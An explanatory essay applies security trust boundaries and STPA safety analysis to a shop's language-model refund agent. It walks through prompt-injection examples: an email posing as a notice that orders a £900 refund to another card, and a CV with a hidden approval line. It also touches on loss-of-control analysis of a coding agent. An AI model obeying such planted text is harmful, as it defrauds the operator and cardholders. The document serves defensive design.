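# Trust boundaries in security threat modeling and system boundaries in safety engineering, applied to language models

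## What are the two kinds of boundary?

Engineers who want to find out how a computer system could go wrong usually start by drawing it and marking boundaries on the drawing. Security engineers, who plan for attackers, mark trust boundaries where data or control passes between parts of the system that they trust to different degrees. Safety engineers, who plan for accidents whether or not anyone intends them, draw a system boundary around the whole system. The things the designers control are inside this boundary, and the people and property the system could harm are outside it.

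Both practices predate large language models. A language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies now connect these models to software that can look up records and move money, so the same model appears in both kinds of diagram, and it is not obvious where it belongs in either.

### A shop's support agent

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to handle its customer email. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the software looks up the order and refunds the customer if the complaint qualifies. Shop policy limits each refund to £100, paid only to the card used for the order.

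The example has seven parts. Customer email can come from anyone who knows the shop's address. The model receives text, called the prompt, and produces text. The agent runtime is the ordinary software that builds the prompt, collects the model's output and carries out the actions requested in it. Developers also use other names for the runtime, such as "harness" in OpenAI's developer documentation page *Functions*. The order database records what each customer bought, at what price and with which card. The refund tool is a small program that takes an order number, an amount and a card, and orders the payment. Shop staff write the policy and take over cases that the software passes to them. The payment processor is a separate company that moves the money.

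An agent here is a language model joined to software that carries out the actions it proposes. In the simplest version of the shop's agent, the policy exists only as two sentences in the prompt, and the refund tool pays any requested amount to any requested card.

Researchers test agents on much the same job. The retail part of *τ-bench* (2024), a standard set of test tasks, has databases of users, products and orders, and a tool for transferring the customer to human staff. *J-tau* (2026) adapts the test to Japanese. In both, a second language model plays the customer, and the agent must use its tools and follow a policy to resolve the customer's request in conversation.

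### Placing the lines

A trust boundary is a line in a system model where data or control passes between parts with different privileges or degrees of trust. Engineers look there for missing checks, because whoever is on the other side may lie about who they are or send something harmful.

A system boundary is the line an analyst chooses to draw between the system under analysis and its environment. The environment is everything outside the line that can affect the system or be harmed by it.

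Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes typical trust boundaries between the public internet and a private network, between one running program and another, and between the memory of ordinary programs and the memory of the operating system's core. A call that crosses a trust boundary often needs authentication (checking who is calling) and authorization (checking whether the caller is allowed to do this). The data it carries may need validation, or the engineer may choose to block that data.

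On the shop's drawing, one trust boundary runs between the customer and the runtime, because anyone can send an email and the shop hasn't vouched for what it says. Another runs between the refund tool and the payment processor, which belong to different companies that each have reason to check the other's messages. The order database should have one too if it runs as a separate service with its own access rights. It is harder to decide whether a boundary belongs between the model and the runtime, where a proposed refund becomes a real one. An engineer who regards the model as a channel for strangers' text will want a boundary and a check there, while one who regards it as part of the shop's own software will not draw one.

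A dashed line on a diagram shows where somebody ought to enforce a trust boundary, but not whether anybody does. The history of the term gives this some support. *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, a Shostack + Friends blog post, traces the phrase through textbooks and finds that the first edition of *Writing Secure Code* (2002) has no trust boundaries, while the second (2003) defines them. Microsoft also came to use the term "security boundary", which in practice has meant a trust boundary that the company has defended robustly over a long time. The post objects that a company that defines a trust boundary ought to commit to it, or publicly abandon it when it is no good.

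The system boundary is instead based on control. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on hazard analysis, call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and advise drawing its boundary to include the parts that the designers have some control over. In their example of a nuclear power plant, a release of radioactive material, a nearby city and the direction of the wind may all contribute to deaths. Engineers cannot control the wind and may not control the city's location, but they can control the release, so the analysis focuses on that.

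The same test puts the runtime, the refund tool and the order database inside the shop's system boundary. The staff are also inside, because the shop trains them and writes their procedures, though an analyst concerned only with the software could leave them out. Customers, their email and cardholders whose money could be misdirected are in the environment. The payment processor is also outside, because the shop depends on it but does not design it. NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a guide from the US standards institute, calls this an "interoperating system", one that interacts with the system of interest so that the two perform a function jointly.

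On Leveson and Thomas's advice, the model belongs inside the system boundary because the shop has some control over it. The shop probably rents the model from an AI company and cannot alter what it learned in training. But the shop chose this model, writes its instructions, decides which tools to connect and can switch it off. The company that trained the model can stay in the environment.

### Trusted and trustworthy

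Security engineers call a part trusted if people rely on it in a way that makes security fail when the part misbehaves. They call it trustworthy if evidence shows that it deserves that reliance. Calling a part trusted is therefore not praise, although it is in everyday speech.

Suppose the shop gives a new cashier the key to the safe. The cashier is now trusted, because the shop loses the money if he turns out to be a thief. Having the key doesn't make him trustworthy, though references and a few years of correct till counts would be evidence that he is. NIST draws a similar distinction. It describes trust as a belief that something will meet expectations, which people can hold with or without grounds, whereas trustworthiness has to be demonstrated. NIST considers trust without demonstrated trustworthiness a significant contributor to risk. It also advises anyone deciding whether to trust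 a part to consider what would happen if the part did not perform, whether through incompetence, deficiency or failure.

"Trusted" describes a part's position in a design, which an engineer can often read from the drawing. Whether the part is "trustworthy" depends on the part itself, and someone has to test or study it to find out. "We trust the model" can mean either, and switching between the two meanings causes a good deal of confusion.

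The trusted parts make up the trusted computing base, which is every part whose failure or compromise would defeat the system's security policy. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines the base a little more narrowly, as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy.

The difference matters for the shop because the simple design has no protection mechanism for the £100 limit. The limit holds only while the model's output complies with a sentence in the prompt. If the model proposes £900, the refund tool pays £900. The model is therefore part of the trusted computing base. The broader definition includes it, but the narrower one could miss it because nobody built the model to protect anything.

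Engineers generally want the trusted computing base to be small, since they have to examine everything in it. One way to shrink it is to move a rule out of the prompt and into code. *τ-bench* includes a tool for exchanging delivered items that has rules in both places. Its code returns an error if it can't find the customer's payment method. The requirement to explain the exchange to the customer and get an explicit yes is in the tool's description, which is text for the model. If the shop's refund tool itself refused any amount over £100 and any card except the one on the order, the model couldn't break either rule however badly it misbehaved, and it would no longer be part of the trusted computing base for this policy.

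### From a prompt to a payment

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt as a sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the computation again on the longer text, until the output is complete. The model outputs only text. Anything else happens only if that text contains a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, and the runtime acts on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers, states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

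Suppose the cracked kettle cost £35 and the order number is 4471. The runtime sends the model the shop's instructions, a list of the available tools and the customer's email. The model outputs a call to the lookup tool with the number 4471. The runtime queries the database, then sends the model the whole text again with the order record added at the end. The model then outputs a call to the refund tool to return £35 for order 4471 to the card on the record. The runtime runs the tool and sends the text again with the result added. The next output is a reply to the customer with no tool call, and the loop ends.

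Anthropic says this loop repeats as long as the model's responses contain tool calls. The model receives a description of each tool and the results of its calls, but never the tool's code. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same flow, in which the application also executes the call, and one of its sample uses is issuing a refund for a lost order.

This means that each of the shop's refunds exists briefly as a short piece of structured text before any money moves. Ordinary code could inspect the text at that point, but in the simple design none does.

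### An email with instructions in it

A different customer emails to complain that the £12 phone case he bought arrived scratched. Below the complaint, he writes in the style of an internal notice that the refund limit for this order is now £900 and that the support system must pay it to a card ending in 0077, which is not the card he used. The runtime copies the email into the prompt along with the shop's own instructions. If the model then produces a refund call for £900 to that card, the runtime passes the call to the refund tool and the shop loses the money.

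This is prompt injection, text from an outsider that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator (here the shop) or its user. Unlike someone telling an ordinary lie, whoever wrote the phone-case email is trying to replace the shop's rules. A customer who falsely claims that her kettle was cracked also wants money she isn't owed, but she is lying about a fact to get it under the existing rules.

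The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and people use it for both the weakness and the text that exploits it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the weakness to developers putting their own instructions and untrusted content into a single prompt, then treating the response as though a robust boundary had kept the two apart, even though current models have no such boundary. In his example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and an applicant hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. When the attacker has no direct access to the AI system and plants text for it to process later, the attack is usually called indirect prompt injection.

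David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A shop would not let a stranger who emails it use its refund tool, so under this rule it should not let a model use that tool while processing the stranger's email. The support agent breaks the rule by design, because the shop wants it to refund people who write in.

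If a safety engineer draws the system boundary based on control, they have good reason to put the model inside it, along with the runtime and the order database. But a security engineer who traces where the text comes from will find that the model produces each refund call from a prompt containing a stranger's words. How should either engineer model a component inside the system boundary that strangers' text can steer?

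## How does a trust boundary work in a data-flow threat model?

A security engineer would start by drawing a diagram of the shop's agent. Threat modeling means working through a system's design, preferably before anyone builds it, to find out how an attacker could misuse it. Tufts University organizes the work around four questions from a book by Adam Shostack: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do a good job? The diagram answers the first question, and the trust boundaries drawn on it mark where the team should look hardest when answering the second.

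### Drawing the shop

A data-flow diagram shows a system as processes, data stores, external entities and the data flows between them, which are drawn as arrows. A process is any running program, and a data store is a place where data is kept, such as a file or database. An external entity is a person, or code outside the designers' control, that sends or receives data. Software engineers used these diagrams before security engineers did. Liebl, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) write in *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* that security engineers added the trust boundary as a fifth symbol to limit how much of a complex system they had to assess.

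The shop's diagram has three processes (the runtime, the model and the refund tool) and one data store, the order database. The customer, the staff and the payment processor are external entities. The runtime exchanges data with the customer, the staff, the model, the database and the refund tool, and the refund tool exchanges data with the payment processor. Each exchange is drawn as two arrows, one in each direction, so the diagram has twelve data flows.

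*Threat Modeling*, a Microsoft article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, gives some rules of thumb for spotting a bad diagram. One is that data doesn't come from nowhere, so every data store needs something that writes to it and something that reads it. The shop's diagram breaks this rule because nothing writes to the order database. It leaves out the shop's website, where customers place their orders. Adding the website as a fourth external entity, with a thirteenth arrow, reveals a path to the model that the designers may have overlooked. Customers type text into the order form, perhaps a delivery note, and the runtime later copies the order record into the prompt. A customer can therefore get text to the model without putting it in an email.

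In the same article's worked example, sales staff send accounting files from their laptops to a central server. The first diagram shows the programs on each laptop. The second replaces them with an external entity, because an attacker doesn't have to use the company's software to contact the server. For the same reason, the shop's diagram doesn't need to show the customer's email program.

### Marking where trust changes

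The dashed line has had more than one name. The second edition of *Writing Secure Code* (2003) defines trust boundaries and shades one in an example to draw attention to the "chokepoint" there. Swiderski and Snyder's *Threat Modeling* (2004) uses the term "privilege boundaries", which separate two processing nodes that have different trust levels or perform actions requiring different trust levels. Hernan and colleagues use "trust boundary" and consider it perhaps the most subjective of the symbols, since you might trust your dentist with your teeth but probably not with your spark plugs.

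In the Shostack + Friends post that traces this history, Shostack questions the word "trust". He says some people in his training courses find the phrase "trust boundary" mystifying, and he asks what would be lost by just saying "boundary". He passes on one answer from Kim Wuyts, who says that "trust" includes privacy, while "security" ignores or excludes it. He also notes the link to the trusted computing base.

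Swiderski and Snyder's term, "privilege boundary", works better for the shop because an engineer can look up who holds which privileges. The runtime can call the refund tool but the model can't, so there is a privilege boundary between them regardless of how much anyone trusts the model.

With that line included, the shop's diagram has seven crossings:

| Crossing | What passes | What an attacker could try |
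|---|---|---|
| Customer and runtime | Email in, reply out | Write from someone else's address |
| Website and order database | Order details in | Hide instructions in a delivery note |
| Runtime and order database | Queries out, records back | Have the agent look up another customer's order |
| Runtime and model | Prompt out, output back | Steer the output toward a refund call |
| Runtime and refund tool | Refund call out, result back | Get a £900 call through |
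| Refund tool and payment processor | Payment order out, confirmation back | Forge or repeat a payment order |
| Staff and runtime | Policy in, difficult cases out | Pass a false story to someone with more authority |

The list is based on the order database and the refund tool each having their own access rights. If the shop runs the refund tool as part of the runtime, with the same rights, there is no trust boundary between the tool and the runtime, and the £900 call crosses one fewer boundary.

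### Six types of threat

STRIDE is a checklist of six types of threat, named after their initials. It came from Kohnfelder and Garg at Microsoft, according to *TRACE* (2026), a paper that surveys threat-modeling methods and proposes a new one. Each type applies only to some of the elements in the diagram:

| Threat | Example in the shop | External entity | Process | Data store | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
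| Spoofing: pretending to be someone else | A stranger poses as a customer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tampering: changing data without permission | Someone alters the card on an order record | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repudiation: doing something, then denying it | A customer denies requesting a refund | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Information disclosure: leaking data | A reply contains another customer's address | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
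| Denial of service: making a system unavailable | Thousands of long emails delay the genuine ones | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining powers one shouldn't have | A customer gets the refund tool to pay £900 | No | Yes | No | No |

The engineer goes through the diagram element by element, asking how each applicable threat could happen there. The shop's small diagram has 68 combinations of element and threat, 39 of which concern the thirteen data flows. *TRACE* lists this "threat explosion" among the known weaknesses of STRIDE, along with its dependence on the quality of the diagram and its lack of a built-in ranking of risks. Hernan and colleagues suggest merging similar elements within the same boundary and spending more effort on the more exposed flows.

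How the engineer draws the language model affects which threats she checks. The shop rents the model, so it may run on the AI company's servers, and she could reasonably draw it as an external entity. Using the table, she would then consider only spoofing and repudiation for the model. She might still catch the £900 refund when she gets to the refund tool, but I would not rely on that. If she draws the model as a process, she considers all six threat types, including elevation of privilege, so she has two chances to catch the refund.

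The phone-case email fits several categories. Its author poses as the shop (spoofing), changes the instructions the model works from (tampering) and gains use of the refund tool (elevation of privilege). Hernan and colleagues advise against worrying too much about terminology, and it doesn't matter much which label the engineer picks as long as she writes the threat down. *TRACE* makes the more serious complaint that STRIDE's categories leave out who the actor is and whether anyone authorized the action. Refunds of £35 and £900 are the same kind of data flow, and only the shop's policy makes one of them wrong.

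A data flow can stay inside a trust boundary, as the refund call does if the runtime and refund tool share their access rights. Hernan and colleagues write that a strict theorist would not worry about such a flow, because the designers trust everything inside the boundary, while a practitioner would reply that anything can fail. They sympathize with both views, so they look at the exposed flows first but don't treat the internal ones as free of risk. In the shop, the practitioner's view is safer, since a customer's words can affect a refund call that never leaves the shop's own software.

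Engineers can use threat trees to go from a general type of threat to a particular attack. These are ready-made lists of ways each threat could happen to each kind of element. In the accounting example, an engineer using the tree for tampering with a data flow would check whether anything stops an attacker from resending a valid message. A salesperson could submit the same sales twice to win a trip to Hawaii. The shop has the same problem, because a customer who has received £35 for her kettle could email again next week and ask for another £35. Both refunds would be under £100 and go to the right card, so the shop could enforce its two rules and still pay twice.

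### Choosing mitigations and checking them

Tufts University lists four ways to deal with a threat. The shop could mitigate the threat of a £900 refund, or make it harder to carry out, by putting the limit in the refund tool's code. It could eliminate the threat by taking the refund tool away from the agent and having staff issue every refund. It could transfer some of the responsibility by having the payment processor reject refunds to any card that wasn't used to pay for the order. Or it could accept the threat, which might be sensible for a £5 refund on a doubtful complaint but not for £900.

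The STRIDE category helps with the choice, because each threat violates a particular security property. Spoofing calls for authentication, and tampering calls for protecting the data's integrity. Elevation of privilege calls for authorization, so the engineer should look for a place to check whether this refund is allowed. A check that every refund call must pass would be a small example of a reference monitor.

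The team then validates its work by checking that the diagram matches what the developers built, that it has dealt properly with each threat, and that it has a test for each problem. For the shop, one test is to send the phone-case email and see whether the refund tool rejects the request. Another is to request the kettle refund twice. If a developer later gives the agent a tool for issuing gift vouchers, the diagram will be out of date and the £100 limit may not cover the new tool. Microsoft also advises teams to challenge their assumptions and to ask what happens if some or all of their security controls fail.

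### Which boundaries will anyone repair?

A team can draw a trust boundary without committing to defend it. For Windows, Microsoft states what it commits to in its published criteria for deciding which reported weaknesses to fix with a security update. If a weakness violates the goal of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough, Microsoft intends to release an update or guidance "where commercially reasonable". Otherwise, by default, it will only consider the problem for a later version of Windows.

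Microsoft intends to fix breaches of the boundary between user mode and kernel mode. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and ordinary programs run outside it in user mode. Microsoft counts it as a breach if a program without administrator rights can access or tamper with the kernel's code or data.

Microsoft says there is no security boundary between an administrator and the kernel. Administrators can already turn off security features and uninstall security updates, so Microsoft counts them as part of Windows' trusted computing base. Showing that an administrator can tamper with the kernel therefore does not show that a boundary failed.

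User Account Control, which asks for an administrator's consent before system-wide changes in Windows, is a defense-in-depth feature. It adds protection, but Microsoft doesn't rely on it to stop an attacker and by default doesn't issue security updates when someone gets around it. According to the Shostack + Friends post, Microsoft gave up on making it a boundary before releasing it, after Andrew Roths and others on an internal security team showed that it was indefensible. It was still useful for getting programs to stop running with administrator rights.

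The shop could sort its controls in the same way. It could treat a £100 limit in the refund tool's code as a boundary and commit to fixing the code if anyone gets past it. Staff who are allowed to change the limit are on the trusted side, so the limit isn't a boundary against them. The sentence about £100 in the prompt is closer to User Account Control. It may prevent some bad refunds and is worth keeping, but if the phone-case email gets around it, the shop can only reword it and hope the new wording stops the next email.

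### Five boundaries in an agent's code

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, applied STRIDE to the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. OpenClaw can run commands, read and write files, control a web browser and use stored passwords. Zhang and colleagues looked for ordinary programming mistakes in the runtime, whereas much of the earlier research on such agents concerned malicious prompts, malicious add-ons or the agent's behavior as a whole.

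Their data-flow diagram has three main trust boundaries: where user input enters the agent, where the agent passes work to its tools and add-ons, and where it contacts outside resources over a network. At each one they asked what data an attacker could control, what privileged operation followed, and which component stood between the two. They left out denial of service because their method examines code without running it, and repudiation because it concerns the integrity of logs. They split tampering in two, since text that enters a prompt and data that steers a tool go wrong in different ways. That left five categories of weakness, which they also express as five boundaries, each with a question for the runtime:

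| Boundary | Question | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Text entering the prompt or memory | Is this text safe to place among trusted instructions? | An email joins the shop's policy in the prompt |
| Data reaching code that acts on it | Is this value safe to act on? | The model's proposed amount reaches the refund tool |
| An action reaching a resource | Does the action stay within its limits? | A lookup reaches only the relevant order |
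| Data leaving the runtime | Is this request, log entry or error message safe to send? | An error message contains a card number |
| A caller reaching a function | Is this caller allowed to use it? | Someone other than the runtime calls the refund tool |

These boundaries mark where checks belong, but OpenClaw does not already enforce them. Every stage of its runtime has the same access to the computer, so no internal privilege boundary contains a mistake in any one stage.

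Zhang and colleagues turned the categories into rules for two programs that scan source code, Semgrep and CodeQL. They collected 602 public notices of security flaws in OpenClaw, published between January 31 and May 15, 2026, and kept the 446 for which they could recover usable vulnerable code. They wrote the rules from the 229 notices published before April 1 and tested them once on the 217 published later. Adding the new rules to the standard ones raised the share of later flaws that Semgrep detected from 21.7% to 66.8%, and the share that CodeQL detected from 13.8% to 75.1%.

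Those figures come from a lenient scoring rule. A scanner got credit for detecting a flaw if it flagged anything in a file that the developers later changed to fix that flaw, so flagging every file would have scored 100%. Each scanner produced over 3,400 warnings on the current OpenClaw code, which has more than 16,000 files. The researchers inspected 25 warnings from each scanner and judged three of each 25 (12%) to be correct. Fifty warnings is a small sample, but it suggests that developers would have to read many false alarms to find the real flaws.

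The new rules did best on mistakes with a recognizable form. For example, detection of file paths that escape their permitted folder rose from 16% to over 80% with both scanners. The rules did much worse when the mistake depended on what the developers had intended. A list of forbidden addresses with one missing looks just like a complete list. Similarly, a refund tool with no £100 limit is good code for a shop that has no such policy, so a scanner would need the shop's policy to detect the missing limit.

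The study also excludes failures that depend on the model's judgment, so it doesn't measure how often a model would obey the phone-case email. Its argument about the runtime still applies to the shop, because a model might refuse a dangerous request, but the refusal won't help if the code that reads the model's output removes it.

### How many threats do people find?

The results of even a sound threat modeling method can depend on who carries it out. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 final-year master's students in computer science apply STRIDE to an online newspaper publishing system over three years of a university course. In the first two years, 41 students worked in ten teams. On average, each team found 21 correct threats, reported five incorrect ones and overlooked 39. The teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour,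 not counting time spent writing them up.

On average, about 81% of the threats a team reported were correct, but the team found only 36% of the threats the researchers expected. Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52, and spending more time didn't reliably help. In the third year, the remaining 16 students analyzed a version with more security mechanisms. About 76% of the threats they reported were correct, and they found 31% of the expected threats.

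The researchers counted missed threats against the published threat trees, which they had also given the students. So the students overlooked most of the applicable threats even with a checklist. Threats that weren't in the trees couldn't count as missed, so the true share overlooked may be higher. However, these were students working on a single system, and experienced security engineers might well do better.

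Later work compared analyzing the diagram one element at a time with analyzing it one interaction at a time. An interaction might be a device sending a command to a gateway. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) had 45 master's students, mostly in pairs, analyze a home monitoring system. On average, 40% of the threats that the element teams reported were correct, compared with 43% for the interaction teams, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the original 2018 experiment, with 110 students in larger teams, the figures were 62% and 58%. The replication didn't count missed threats, so it can't confirm or contradict the low coverage in the earlier study.

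In the replication, the students identified fewer repudiation and elevation-of-privilege threats than threats of the other types. This matters for the shop because the £900 refund is an elevation of privilege. Part of the reason may be that STRIDE applies elevation of privilege only to processes, so analysts have fewer occasions to think of it. Mbaka and Tuma, however, suggest that the students didn't understand well enough how attackers exploit weaknesses to gain privileges.

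A company may also care more about finding serious threats than about finding many. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in an industrial case study. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left risk until last, and discussed in more detail whether an attack was feasible. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The study found no difference in productivity. This is a reason for the shop to start with the refund tool and the money it can move, rather than work through all 68 combinations in order.

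The available symbols also affect what analysts notice. Liebl and colleagues extended the data-flow diagram for internet-connected devices by adding symbols for sensors, motors and communication interfaces. They argue that people who don't know how to draw a component may leave it out. In their experiment, 12 students analyzed a shoulder-worn health monitor with the extended diagram and 14 with the ordinary one. They conclude from this and a separate survey with interviews that the extension can reveal many additional attacks, although they were testing their own technique on a small group. Ordinary data-flow diagrams have no symbol for a language model, so the shop's engineer has to use the same circle for the model as for the refund tool. The circle doesn't show that an email can change what the model does.

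A complete list of the threats to each element could still miss some threats to the system. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, cites a study of an electrical-grid monitoring testbed in which STRIDE worked well for individual components but could miss threats that arise only from interactions between them. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge the same gap, and add that threats often appear only when engineers join systems into larger ones, because this breaks assumptions the smaller systems relied on. The shop can lose £900 even if the runtime correctly copies the phone-case email into the prompt and the refund tool correctly pays the amount in the call it receives.

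## How does safety engineering separate a system from its environment?

Safety engineers often deal with losses in which every part worked correctly. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when rental cars brought the car ferries on the coast of Washington state to a standstill. A local rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. The device worked as intended, but its designers had apparently not considered that cars on a ferry move with their engines off. The device disabled the rental cars on board, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived to remove them.

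To catch a problem like this, an engineer has to consider the system's surroundings, and so has to decide where the system ends. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, calls this choice arbitrary, but she gives a reason for drawing the boundary around the conditions that designers have some control over. We can expect designers to eliminate or control a hazard only if it is in something they design.

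### Hazards, environments and losses

Leveson defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions. In short:

hazard + worst-case environmental conditions ⇒ loss

A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. Leveson includes property damage and failed missions as well as deaths and injuries, so £900 paid to a fraudster counts as a loss.

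The system boundary determines which conditions belong to the hazard and which belong to the environment. If the analyst moves the boundary, the hazard that leads to a given loss can change.

Leveson's main example is a chemical plant. People die if the plant releases toxic chemicals, the wind blows the chemicals toward them, and they live close enough and have not evacuated. The plant's designers control only the release. If the analyst draws the boundary around the plant, the hazard is an uncontrolled release, and the wind and the nearby housing are in the environment. A release on a day when the wind blows away from the houses is still a hazard, though engineers would commonly call it an incident rather than an accident. Because the definition of a hazard assumes "worst-case" environmental conditions, the designers can't rely on a favorable wind. They also shouldn't rely on the nearby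 land staying empty, because people tend to move closer to such plants over time, to live near their jobs or to buy cheaper land.

Local government has some control over where people live, through zoning laws, and it can plan evacuations. If the analyst widens the system boundary to include the government, houses beside the plant with no evacuation plan become a condition that somebody inside the system can prevent. Leveson also holds the plant's designers responsible for giving emergency planners the information they need.

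Leveson wants hazards to be states that the system should never be in. Other people use the word differently. In aviation it often means something in the environment, such as a mountain in an aircraft's path, but Leveson would say that the hazard is the aircraft flying too close to the mountain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Leveson objects to definitions of this sort because almost every system state has the potential to do harm. For example, a plane in the air does, but the designer of an air traffic control system can't keep every plane on the ground.

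Under the broader definition, the support agent's ability to pay refunds is itself a hazard, even though paying refunds is its job. Under Leveson's definition, the hazard is a refund that breaks the shop's policy. Like the mountain, the phone-case email is dangerous but is part of the environment, and the shop can't stop people from writing it.

### The same door in a building and on a train

Engineers can't find all of a component's hazards by studying it on its own, because some hazards depend on where it is installed, which engineers can't tell from its mechanism. An automatic door, for example, might close on someone wherever it is. In a building, Leveson points out, it might also trap people during a fire, so a designer could reasonably require it to open whenever anyone asks. On a moving train, the same door could let a passenger fall out if it met this requirement.

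Leveson concludes that engineers have to work from the top down. They identify the train's hazards, trace them to the door, and turn each one into a constraint, which is a condition the design must satisfy to prevent the hazard. Some constraints conflict. The door must open only when the train has stopped at a platform, but passengers must also be able to escape between stations. Leveson's version lets the door open away from a platform in an emergency if the train has stopped. A designer who knew only the platform rule might build a door that trapped passengers during a fire.

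The shop's refund tool has the same problem as the door. A £900 refund would be far too much for a phone case but normal for a sofa, so a developer selling one refund tool to many shops couldn't know which amounts were dangerous. The support agent also has conflicting constraints. It must not pay more than the policy allows, but it must refund customers who are owed money. An agent that refused every refund would stay within the £100 limit but fail those customers.

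### Who controls what

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. The analyst first defines the losses, the system boundary, the hazards and the constraints, then draws a diagram called a control structure. She uses the diagram to look for commands that could lead to a hazard, then works out why someone or something might give those commands and why a safe command might not be carried out correctly.

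Each controller in the diagram is a person, organization or machine that makes decisions about a process. It sends the process commands, called control actions, and receives feedback about the results. It also has a set of beliefs about the process, called its process model. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on and off, and its feedback is a temperature reading. If the sensor is beside a sunny window, the thermostat's process model will be wrong and the room will be cold, even though the heater works.

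In the shop's diagram, each controller is above what it controls, so control actions point down and feedback about what happened points up. The staff are at the top. They set the policy, decide difficult cases and can switch the agent off. The agent is below them and sends calls to the refund tool, which orders payments from the payment processor.

A data-flow diagram of the same shop has many of the same boxes, but it doesn't show who has authority over whom. A customer's email can cause a refund, but customers don't control the agent. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a pilot who declares an emergency and gets a response from air traffic control, but has no authority over it. The shop's analyst should draw an email as an ordinary input rather than a control action. The phone-case email works when the agent treats this input as a command from the staff.

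Leveson and Thomas warn that a control structure "does not assume obedience". An arrow from air traffic control to the pilots means only that the designers have provided, or will provide, a way to send instructions. The controllers may send the wrong one, the radio may fail, or the pilots may disregard it, sometimes for good reasons. Feedback can also be late, wrong or missing. In the shop, the sentence about £100 in the prompt is an arrow from the staff to the agent, and drawing it does not show that the agent will comply.

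To find unsafe control actions, the analyst considers four possibilities for each command:

- The controller doesn't give the command when it should. The agent fails to refund a customer who is owed £35.
- The controller gives the command when it shouldn't. The agent requests £900 for a phone case.
- The controller gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order. The agent requests a refund before it looks up the order.
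- The command stops too soon or lasts too long. This applies to continuous actions such as braking, but not to a single refund.

Every entry has to include the context that makes the command unsafe, as in "The agent requests a £35 refund for an order that the shop has already refunded." Without the detail about the earlier refund, the entry would describe a request that may be correct.

The analyst writes these entries down even when a safeguard exists. If the refund tool already rejects amounts over £100, the £900 request still goes on the list, because the safeguard may not work as intended. The list can be long. The analyst can rank the entries by the severity of the losses, but STPA doesn't estimate how likely each one is.

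Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to an imaginary AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. Their control structure places a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent above the company's code. In one unsafe control action, the safety team shuts down the agent after it has already produced harmful output. This could happen even if the team made the right decision, because the warning sat in a queue or the approval procedure took too long. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not confirm that any of this happens at a real company.

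### Three boundaries around the support agent

The shop's analyst could draw the system boundary in three places, counting the order database as one of the tools:

| Inside the boundary | Hazard | Environment | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model outputs a refund call that the shop's instructions forbid | The prompt, runtime, tools, staff, payment processor and customers | The AI company that trains the model |
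| Model, runtime and tools | The software orders a refund over £100 or to a card not used for the order | The staff, payment processor, customers and their email | The shop's developers |
| Model, runtime, tools, staff and payment processor | The shop and its processor pay a refund that breaks the policy | Customers, other cardholders, their banks and the AI company | The shop's managers, along with the staff, developers and processor |

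If the boundary contains only the model, the worst-case environment includes a persuasive email and a refund tool that pays any amount. The AI company can train the model to resist such emails, but it doesn't know each shop's refund limit and can't put one in the tool. Eclipse's *RAFIA STPA glossary*, a guide to using STPA on software, notes that software alone does not typically lead to losses. Software has to run somewhere, and that setting may determine which losses are possible. For example, the model's call for a £900 refund is only text until the runtime acts on it.

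The AI company can still measure how well the model follows instructions in general. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that benchmark results, including those for safety and alignment, describe a component. They consider good results necessary but not enough to establish that a system is safe. A model that resisted almost every malicious email would be a real improvement for the shop, but a worst-case environment includes an email that the model fails to resist.

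Once the runtime and tools are inside the boundary, the description of the hazard no longer needs to mention the model. This follows Leveson and Thomas's advice to leave individual components out of hazard descriptions, because naming one makes other causes easier to overlook. For example, a bug that adds a zero to the refund could cause the same hazard as a misled model. The developers can prevent the hazard by putting the limit and the card check in the refund tool's code. They still can't control what customers write, but a malicious email would have to get past that code as well as the model.

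The staff are outside this boundary, however. Suppose the agent passes the phone-case complaint to a staff member with a note that the customer is entitled to £900, and she pays him by hand. The shop has lost the money, but the hazard in the table never occurred, because the shop's software never ordered a refund over £100.

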